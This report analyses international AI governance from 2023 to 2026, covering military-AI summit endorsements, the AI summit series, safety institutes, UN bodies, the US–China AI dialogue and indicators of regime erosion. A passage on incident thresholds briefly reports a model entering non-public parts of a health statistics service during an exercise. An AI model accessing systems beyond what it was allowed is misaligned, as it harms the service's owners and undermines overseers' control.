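China endorsed the Call to Action at the first summit, in The Hague, but not the longer blueprint at the second, in Seoul. The United States stayed out too 17 months after Seoul. Press summaries tend to blur the first two summits. The Reuters report carried by Asia Financial, for example, describes both as occasions when around 60 nations, excluding China, endorsed a blueprint. A reader who relied on it would think that China had endorsed neither document.

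The number of endorsers stayed at about 60 in 2024, then fell suddenly in 2026. The list of names already showed a warning sign in 2024, because one of the two leading AI powers was missing.

The number of countries endorsing the text fell by about 40%, from about 60 in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña. Attendance fell from roughly 90 countries to 85, and the share endorsing the text fell from about two thirds to 41%. At Seoul's rate, about 57 of the 85 would have endorsed it. Lower attendance therefore accounts for about three of the roughly 25 lost endorsements, and the lower rate of endorsement for the other 22.

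These are net figures. At least 25 of the countries that endorsed the Seoul text did not endorse the next one, and the number is higher if any of the 35 countries that endorsed the later text were new. The 2026 figure was counted at the end of the summit. Governments sometimes need weeks to get approval at home, as the slow growth in endorsements of the Political Declaration suggests, so a fair comparison would use totals from the same length of time after each summit.

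### Did support erode, or did the commitments grow?

The simplest interpretation of the fall is that governments had become less willing to restrain military AI. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their future relations, made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. The Netherlands endorsed the text, so he was describing a general pressure on governments rather than explaining a refusal.

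The other interpretation is that fewer governments endorsed the 2026 text because its commitments were firmer. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text was not binding. If so, the text may still be more useful, because 35 governments following specific principles may achieve more than 60 endorsing a vague appeal.

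This more hopeful account has problems. The Seoul text was already more detailed than the one from The Hague, yet the number of countries endorsing it hardly changed, although China dropped out. The 2026 text was also easier to accept because its national security clause let each government decide what to share. And if concern about relations with Washington kept some countries away, they might have refused a weaker text too.

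The two explanations may fit different countries. For the United States, a change of policy seems more likely, because it had also voted against the Assembly's undemanding resolution on military AI two months earlier. There is less evidence that the other governments had lost interest in the subject. Only ten states voted against that resolution or abstained, and another 16 did not vote. So at least 24 of the 50 countries that attended A Coruña without endorsing the text must have voted for the resolution, and probably more did. These countries were still willing to discuss military AI, but not to endorse these principles at that moment.

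The names of the countries that dropped out after Seoul would help to show why they did. If most were close American partners, worry about Washington would be a likely cause. If they had little in common except objections to the same two or three principles, the text would be the better explanation. Governments could also say which passages they could not accept. A refusal without a stated objection would be a worse sign than a detailed complaint, because the organisers could not respond by changing the text.

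How governments act after the summit is also evidence. A government that declined to endorse the principles but later published its own rules for testing military AI would still seem interested. The pessimistic account would be a better fit for a government that stopped sending senior officials and no longer mentioned the Seoul blueprint.

The organisers could test the two explanations at the next summit by inviting every government to reaffirm the Seoul blueprint separately from any new text. If about 60 did so, the stronger wording of 2026 would probably explain most of the fall. If only about 35 did, the wording would be an unlikely explanation.

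## AI summits, UN bodies and the US–China dialogue, 2023 to 2026

Governments have also set up arrangements for AI in general, and within three years most of these arrangements had changed their name, membership or stated purpose. Several may never have become regimes, in which case these changes would not be erosion, though they resemble it.

A regime in Krasner's sense does not need legal force, but its members must share expectations about how each will behave. One rough test is whether a member that stopped taking part would have to explain why, as Russia still did when it cited the pandemic as its reason for refusing inspections in January 2022. If a government can skip a report or a meeting without anyone asking why, there is probably no shared expectation yet.

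### Four summits

| Summit | Official name | Endorsed by | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 58 countries | No | No | Yes |
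| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). The United States and China both agreed to the summit's declaration (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). The declaration committed governments to little beyond sharing research and meeting again, and they did both. A scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also came out of the summit and has since appeared in several editions.

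In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. The leaders of ten countries and the EU also issued a shorter declaration that listed innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable AI", which TRT World says 58 countries endorsed, but they gave quite different reasons. In his Paris speech, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Counting refusals alone would group a government that wanted fewer rules with one that wanted more said about security.

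Both countries returned a year later. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, lists the United States, China, the EU and Britain among those that adopted the New Delhi declaration. The reported number of adopters varies by date and source. India's technology minister first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The Indian newspaper The Pioneer reported a different number in its headline, *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

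The number of endorsing countries therefore roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, but the number attending more than quadrupled, so the share that endorsed fell. All the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to its declaration. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer, and on the minister's figures about 73% of them endorsed the text.

### From safety to access

The texts also changed in what they were about.

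| Text | Safety and risk | Access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | The main subject, including possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models | A secondary aim, mostly about helping developing countries |
| Seoul | Thresholds for severe risk | Inclusion becomes one of three goals |
| Paris | "Safe" is one of several qualities that AI should have | The first of six priorities |
| New Delhi | One of seven pillars, on secure and trusted systems | The first pillar, on democratising AI resources |

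*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, affirms in its first paragraph that people should design, develop, deploy and use AI "in a manner that is safe". It also gives companies that build unusually powerful systems a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them. The New Delhi text, reprinted in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), opens with the Indian principle of welfare for all and the belief that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

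*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) presents this as a welcome and decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. If that is right, the principle behind the summits changed, which Krasner would class as the end of a regime rather than an adjustment within it.

But each host chooses its summit's theme, so the texts may reflect the priorities of Britain, South Korea, France and India rather than what the other governments had stopped believing. Most of the countries at the New Delhi summit have no company that builds frontier models, so they are much more likely to worry about getting access to AI than about testing it. They would probably have said so in 2023 if Britain had invited them. No government has renounced the Bletchley declaration, just as neither side renounced the Helsinki principles in the speeches Kühn studied.

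The New Delhi declaration is weaker than the Bletchley declaration only in putting less emphasis on severe risks, so that is the only weakening that could explain why support grew. Neither text is binding. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi principles as voluntary, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

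The Paris summit is also evidence against a simple trade-off between how strong a text is and how many countries support it. Its declaration was much softer on severe risk than the Bletchley Park declaration, yet two countries that had signed the earlier text, including the United States, did not sign it. The change of administration a few weeks earlier explains the American refusal better than the strength of the text does. The new administration later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but in the same month it declined to endorse the more specific principles on military AI at the REAIM summit. It therefore seems to have objected to particular contents rather than to joint texts in general.

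A regime may have been starting to form after the Bletchley Park summit. Governments had a shared belief about the danger, a norm for companies and a practice of naming the next summit's host. That practice has continued, and Switzerland is due to host in 2027. But the summits changed subject before the shared belief had much time to affect what governments did. When the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, other governments could be disappointed, but it had broken no promise they could complain about.

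### The companies' promises and the institutes

The most precise commitments in the series came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. Four more companies joined later.

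These commitments required each company to publish a framework by a deadline, so anyone could check whether it had. About twelve of the twenty companies had published one by spring 2025, several in the last days before the summit. The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect. But each company defined "intolerable" risk for itself, and no outside body decides whether a company has followed its own framework. A company that changes its thresholds may have learned something or may have become less cautious, and the Seoul text does not help to tell which.

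Governments meanwhile set up public institutes to test models. Those of nine countries and the EU formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. Then the names began to change:

- In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons and would leave aside bias and freedom of speech.
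- In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks now included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.
- In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" too and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network's members had kept running joint tests, including one in 2025 on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), although these announcements could easily have given the impression that the network was failing. Testing methods are also the part of the original remit that an American administration hostile to the word "safety" could still accept. If the new name kept the United States in the network, it probably helped the network survive.

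The change in the American remit seems more serious than the change of name. An institute that compares test results with foreign partners while resisting their regulations has two purposes that may conflict, and its partners may start to wonder which one it is serving. Even so, this network is closer to a regime than the summits are. Its members are specialists who meet between summits and depend on each other for comparable results. Keohane thought this kind of regular contact made regimes durable. If one institute stopped joining the tests, its partners would notice immediately.

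### The G7 reporting framework

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code lists eleven actions, such as assessing risks before release and reporting on a model's limits. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. It published the first 20 reports that April.

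The framework resembles the Vienna Document's annual exchange of information, except that companies report instead of states and nobody inspects them. Participation is voluntary and companies write their own answers, so a report can show that a company is still willing to explain itself but can't confirm that its explanation is true.

The reports are still worth following because they are public and companies are meant to update them. A single report is only a gesture, but if a company reports every year, and investors or officials ask questions when it is late, it has established a practice that can weaken. One round of 20 reports is too little to show that anyone relies on them.

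### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

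The United States made its opposition explicit in September 2025, when an American official told the Security Council that it rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The votes against added to the record of disagreement but did not stop the panel, whereas a single objection could have stopped it under the consensus rule of the CCW expert group.

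The Dialogue's design makes its results hard to judge. Delegates do not negotiate commitments, and the co-chairs of each meeting summarise the discussion. The first meeting therefore could not fail to adopt a text, as NPT review conferences have, and it produced no commitments that governments could later break. A better measure is whether governments use the panel's reports, for example by citing them when they write their own rules.

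The UN has set up what Krasner calls procedures before its member states have agreed on what any government should do about AI. It has a timetable, a panel and a way of appointing the panel's members. The American vote was a refusal to join something new, so it should not be counted as erosion. It would be a sign of erosion if a government that had supported the panel began to withhold experts or money.

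### Two descriptions of one dialogue

The United States and China took a first step in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries went further in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. When the visit ended on 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other.

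ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same. Each has an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. They differ in these respects:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
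| President Trump's term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The Chinese phrase in the last row comes from a foreign ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The quarrel over the name seems harmless, and China handled it politely. The White House also claimed an agreement that Beijing would neither confirm nor deny. This matters slightly more, because the same thing happened two months later over a more important subject.

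The two sides also emphasised different topics. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed common categories of risk, detailed rules for reporting incidents and a voice for more countries in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two governments to agree which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what would happen if one failed to report. If they adopted such rules, the channel would have the beginnings of a regime.

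### Trade, chips and the November exchange

The AI dialogue was part of a larger bargain. The September summit also produced a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts, and the governments extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that Taiwan and technology competition remained unresolved. The officials in charge of the AI talks, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, also negotiated on trade.

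The two September texts attach no condition about tariffs or chips to their sentences on AI, so this was not the kind of issue linkage that held up the adapted CFE Treaty. But when the same few people handle both AI and trade, a dispute over one can easily spread to the other. Such a dispute arose on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

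Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen anyway, and in its account of the meeting China promised more cooperation on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that the account did not mention chips. Leaving out the chip dispute may have protected the AI talks, but it also means the public record would not show whether anyone had made a threat in private.

It is hard to establish whether the exchange promised for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date on 17 November. A week later, Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was already proposing what the two countries should discuss next, but a caption beside it still listed the dialogue as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported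 that both sides had confirmed a round for the 27th. This single report of a plan does not establish that the officials met.

The wording makes the question even less clear, because the governments promised an "exchange" without saying at what level. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so either government could claim that the presidents' conversation fulfilled the promise. An observer might therefore be wrong to record the deadline as either missed or met. It would be much easier to tell if the two sides had named the officials, the place and the day in September.

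### A spoken promise and an undefined incident

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced a more ambitious commitment, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

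The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes an interview in which Bessent also described the promise in two different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation" may begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target during a battle that a general has ordered would break the first version but satisfy the second. If China fielded such a drone, the US could call it a breach and China could reply that it had never promised not to. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

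The incident channel has a similar gap, because the governments have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on what might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shut down by an accidental cyber attack.

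A real case shows how much Triolo's and Chan's thresholds differ. OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and that it had found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to alert Beijing, while Chan's probably would not have. Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report incidents it does not know about, so both would first need to make their own companies report to them.

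Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. Even a modest channel could be useful in a crisis, and repeated use might turn it into a regime. For example, one government might send an alert about an embarrassing accident, and the other might respond calmly and later report an accident of its own. After a few such cases, a government that stayed silent about a serious accident would have to explain why. In late 2026 it could still reasonably say that nobody had agreed what it was supposed to report.

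## Which indicators can be observed in AI arrangements

Scholars developed these warning signs for agreements on trade, money and weapons. This report applies them to AI by inference, and the verdicts below do not rest on a published test. A related paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), rates governance arrangements on six "dimensions of strain". It finds that the IAEA's nuclear safeguards divide authority clearly between international and national bodies, but depend on states to correct violations, and those states may have other interests. Such ratings describe an institution at one moment, so they don't show the change needed for a warning sign.

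| Indicator | Measure | Where to look | Main error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in relative capability | Lag between two countries' best models; shares of computing power | Capability indices, chip estimates | Methods disagree by months; smuggled and rented chips | Observable |
| Issue linkage | Statements that make AI talks depend on chips, trade or Taiwan | Summit texts, ministry statements, export rules | Private threats leave no record | Partly |
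| Unequal gains | Access to chips and models; complaints | Chip estimates, prices, speeches | Unequal gains from AI are not unequal gains from an agreement | Partly |
| Non-compliance | Promised acts that did not happen on time | Published reports and frameworks | Nobody can clearly break a vague promise | Not yet, between states |
| Protracted talks | Time between mandates; passages still unsettled | Mandates, successive drafts | Slow talks may be serious talks | Observable |
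| Negative expectations | Predictions of failure; preparations for it | Speeches, budgets | Few commitments exist to have expectations about | Not yet |
| Changed principles | Passages that governments drop or reinterpret | Texts, speeches | Each host chooses its own theme | Partly |
| Falling participation | Who endorses, who attends, at what rank | Lists of endorsers and delegates | A new text may explain the fall | Observable |

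### Relative capability

Researchers measure the gap in AI capabilities between countries more closely than any other sign, but their results differ by months. A common method is to combine each model's results on many tests into one score, then calculate how much earlier the leading country reached that score. Using this method, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

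CAISI (2026), the US government's testing institute, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while the developer's own figures imply a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a well-known set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6, an American model, scored 91%. On a private test of moving programs from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Claude 60%. CAISI's estimate is favoured by the fact that developers can't prepare for a test they have never seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it had the results. But CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China in AI, so it has a stake in the comparison too.

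The *2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the gap "has effectively closed". The best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). According to Rogelberg (2026), Stanford measured the gap in Arena scores, which come from users who compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Someone who wants help with a letter may like two models equally well even if only one could break into a computer network. The CAISI and Epoch measures have a weakness too. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that both test models with simple standard tools rather than the coding programs that developers train them to use.

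For detecting a shift in power, following one series with a consistent method matters more than knowing the true gap. If Epoch's estimate fell from seven months to three, something would probably have changed, even if Epoch had the size of the gap wrong. An observer who switched from CAISI's estimate to Stanford's would mistake the difference between them for a change in the gap. Small movements in any series mean little because the estimates are uncertain. Epoch gives the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps with the American GPT-5.5's range of 155.4 to 165.8.

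Researchers also estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which users can reach only through their developers. This gap is easy to mistake for the one between the two countries. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned against applying this result to other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October, but it used a different set of tests, so the two results don't show that the gap widened again.

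Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI has released one too, and Alibaba offers its Qwen3-Max only through its own service. The open-weight lag measures how quickly a capability spreads. If the United States and China agreed to restrict a dangerous kind of model, they could use the lag to estimate how long they had before outsiders could download something similar.

Computing power is easier to define than capability but harder to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at a little over 5% at the end of 2025, because it leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that they rent abroad. Smuggling is the largest known source of error. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought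 China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and the highest would be more than half. A fall in legal sales to China could therefore reflect either a real loss of capability or a change of supplier.

Firms own most AI chips, whereas governments owned the tanks counted in the CFE Treaty's annual data. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, sometimes to foreign customers, and their government may have limited control over how they use the rest. Public indices compare two countries' industries, which is only a rough guide to what their governments could do in a conflict. The indices also miss military systems and many unreleased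 models. Even so, an outsider can follow this sign from month to month, which no outsider could do with Soviet tank production.

### Issue linkage

The clearest evidence of linkage would be an official statement that one side will report AI incidents only if the other relaxes its chip controls. The US and Chinese texts of September 2026 contained no such condition. Postponing an AI meeting a few days after a new export rule would be weaker evidence, especially if neither government explained the delay.

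Chip policy changes too often for a change alone to count as linkage. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and a rule in January allowed licences case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. By November the Commerce Department was tightening its controls again. An observer who treated each reversal as a threat to the AI dialogue would have raised repeated alarms.

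Taiwan is a special case because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. A crisis over the island would disrupt AI in both the United States and China, even if no official mentioned the AI talks. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions.

This indicator is partly observable because officials can also make threats in private. An observer could still record the dates of meetings and of new trade measures, and check whether the two repeatedly fall close together.

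### Who gains, and who complains

Unequal gains from AI are easy to document. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Grieco's theory, however, is about gains from an *agreement*, and the country with more computing power can gain less from one. Suppose the United States and China capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. American firms have more chips, so at first they would give up more, and an American senator could complain that the cap helps China catch up. A Chinese official could reply that the cap preserves the American lead, because the best existing models are American. Both complaints are reasonable, and nobody could tell from statistics on data centres which government was more likely to leave. As long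 as governments have agreed only to talk, information is almost the only thing they can gain unequally.

Most developing countries are mainly concerned with access to AI, and many of them endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which put access first. Two useful measures for them are the open-weight lag and price. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A country with no AI company of its own can therefore use a fairly recent model cheaply if it can obtain or rent the chips.

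If open-weight developers stopped releasing their best models, a country that had been promised access would have a stronger grievance, and the date of the change would be public. The most informative complaint would come from a government that had endorsed the New Delhi text and later declared that it had never received that access.

### Non-compliance when there is little to break

Many commitments in AI arrangements are too vague for anyone to tell what would violate them, and nobody checks whether the precise ones are kept.

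The Biological Weapons Convention clearly bans members from developing biological weapons, but it has no formal inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Before that, an observer who counted only proven breaches would have thought the convention was working well. The spoken US–Chinese promise about humans and military decisions also has no formal inspections, and its rule is unclear.

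For now, outsiders can check promises to produce something specific by a set date, such as the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Governments have made hardly any promises this precise to each other.

Arms control history suggests first watching whether the parties still follow agreed procedures, such as holding regular meetings. Wasil and colleagues report that the New START commission, where the US and Russia discussed compliance, held no session after October 2021. The US government formally found Russia in non-compliance 15 months later, in January 2023. If an AI agreement required officials to meet twice a year, a missed meeting could give a similar warning even if nobody could see what either side was training.

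### Talks, expectations and principles

The length of **protracted talks** is easy to measure. If the expert group on autonomous weapons uses its whole new mandate, governments will have discussed the subject for 14 years by 2028. Length alone is weak evidence, as the Cold War talks on troop cuts showed. Comparing successive drafts of the Geneva text is more useful. If the same three paragraphs stay unsettled for years, governments probably have a real disagreement about them. Some governments may not want a result if settled paragraphs are repeatedly reopened.

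**Negative expectations** are harder to observe because so few AI commitments exist for anyone to be pessimistic about. They would also be harder to interpret under a future limit on AI, because most proposals for one include an end, since a permanent limit would give up much of AI's benefit. Officials who predict the end of such an agreement may simply be describing the plan. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, examines a cap on training that NATO's members and China would raise once an agreed condition was met. Raising the cap at that point would show that the agreement works, but raising it early because one party threatened to leave would be erosion.

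An annual survey could measure expectations cheaply by asking the same specialists whether they think the next meeting or report will be on time. Their answers could be wrong, but the survey would show in which year confidence suddenly fell.

**Changed principles** can be observed in texts. Kühn's method of coding speeches would work for the AI summits, which have produced several years of public statements. Each host chooses its summit's theme, so it would be better to follow one government through all the summits than to compare the declarations. If that government's ministers warned about catastrophic risk in 2023 and had stopped mentioning it by 2026, the host's choice of theme would explain only part of the change.

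### What consensus hides

Under a consensus rule, governments often deal with disagreement by removing the disputed passage. Suppose five governments are discussing a draft with ten provisions, and each objects to two. If they all object to the same two, eight provisions survive. If each objects to a different two, none survive, even though every government was willing to accept eight of the ten and a vote on each provision would have passed them all by four to one. In both cases, the chair can report consensus because nobody objects to what is left.

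A count of adopted texts would miss nearly all the dissent. The share of the draft that survives into the adopted text is a better measure, as the last-minute deletions in Geneva in September 2026 showed, but it can be measured only where the chair publishes drafts. Some other signs of dissent are visible even where the drafts are secret.

- **Reservations.** A government can join a consensus and then explain which parts it does not accept or how it interprets them. These statements are most informative when they change, for example when a government begins to qualify a sentence that it used to accept without comment.
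- **Rank of delegations.** A government that sends a minister one year and a junior diplomat the next may have lost interest. It may also have had an election that week, so one meeting proves little.
- **Missed reports.** Outsiders can see a missing report only if someone publishes a list of who has reported. Otherwise silence looks the same as compliance.
- **Rival forums.** *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the possibility that AI governance will become a regime complex. In that case a new forum is not a bad sign by itself. Attendance at both forums would show whether states had added a meeting or abandoned one.

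Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. Members that want newer controls can still adopt them at home, so a widening gap between national lists and the common one would show that the arrangement is weakening.

Falling participation by major powers is the easiest of these signs to see, provided the observer checks who endorsed a text as well as how many did. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 REAIM text. According to Epoch's figures, those two countries have received about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022, so the 35 endorsers together have at most 18%. The endorsers of the Seoul text, which included the United States, had at least 72%. Measured by share of computing power, the fall in participation looks much larger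 than the drop from 60 endorsers to 35, though the change in American policy accounts for nearly all of it.

### Two clauses compared

The wording of a clause can determine whether outsiders will see a breach. The REAIM text of 2026 calls for governments to share information on their oversight of military AI "where consistent with national security". A hypothetical clause could instead require each government to notify the others within 30 days when anyone on its territory starts a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. This would be milder than the limits on training runs that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses, because it would not restrict training.

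| What a government does | Under "where consistent with national security" | Under the 30-day duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing for a year | No breach, since it may consider everything too sensitive | A breach only if a large run took place |
| Sends a notice on day 45 | No deadline to miss | A breach that every member can see |
| Announces that it will withhold a notice for security reasons | No breach | An open breach |
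| Hides a large run | Probably no breach | A breach, but invisible without other evidence |
| Splits one large run into two smaller ones | No breach | Depends on how the text defines a run |
| Allows a dangerous model to be trained below the limit | No breach | No breach |

Observers would learn almost nothing from the first clause, because each government judges its own case. It would still have some value, since a government that shares information for three years and then stops has changed its behaviour. But other governments could not call this a breach, and they might hesitate to ask about it.

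The invented duty would reveal late notices and open refusals, but detecting secret runs would require other evidence. The first row shows another gap, because a government that sends nothing may have had nothing to report. The negotiators could close that gap by requiring a report every quarter, even when there were no large runs, so that failing to send one would be a breach.

Because the duty would apply only above 10²⁵ operations, it could cover fewer and fewer of the important models as developers learn to train them with less computation. That would weaken the regime without any breach, much as "voluntary" export limits weakened GATT. By Epoch's rough estimates, training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, so the duty would have covered both. It would not have covered Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train,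 although its score of 148.2 on Epoch's index is close to GPT-5's 150.0.

The deadline could also allow a training run to finish before the notice arrives. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 29 days, so a notice on day 30 could come too late to stop a dangerous run. It would still come soon enough to show whether governments were keeping their promise. Ten thousand chips are only about 1.5% of Epoch's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China, so records of legal sales could not rule out a hidden run of this size.

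### Making erosion visible

Detecting a decline requires a baseline. The parties to the CFE Treaty declared their weapons when they signed, and AI powers could declare their largest data centres and the number of chips in each on a fixed date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, starts with modest steps such as tracking chips and opening secure channels between senior officials. Its later measures include banning training above a strict threshold and monitoring how chips are made and used. The US–Chinese incident channel resembles the proposed secure channels, but the two governments have not announced anything like a chip declaration.

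After the baseline, the parties would have to exchange data regularly, and annual exchanges like those under the Vienna Document would probably be too infrequent. A state that broke an agreement just after its annual report could hide the breach for almost a year, which is longer than the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the question of which type of agreement would least improve the first defector's chance of winning a renewed race. Quarterly reports would be better by that standard because they would leave less time for a secret head start, as long as someone could check them.

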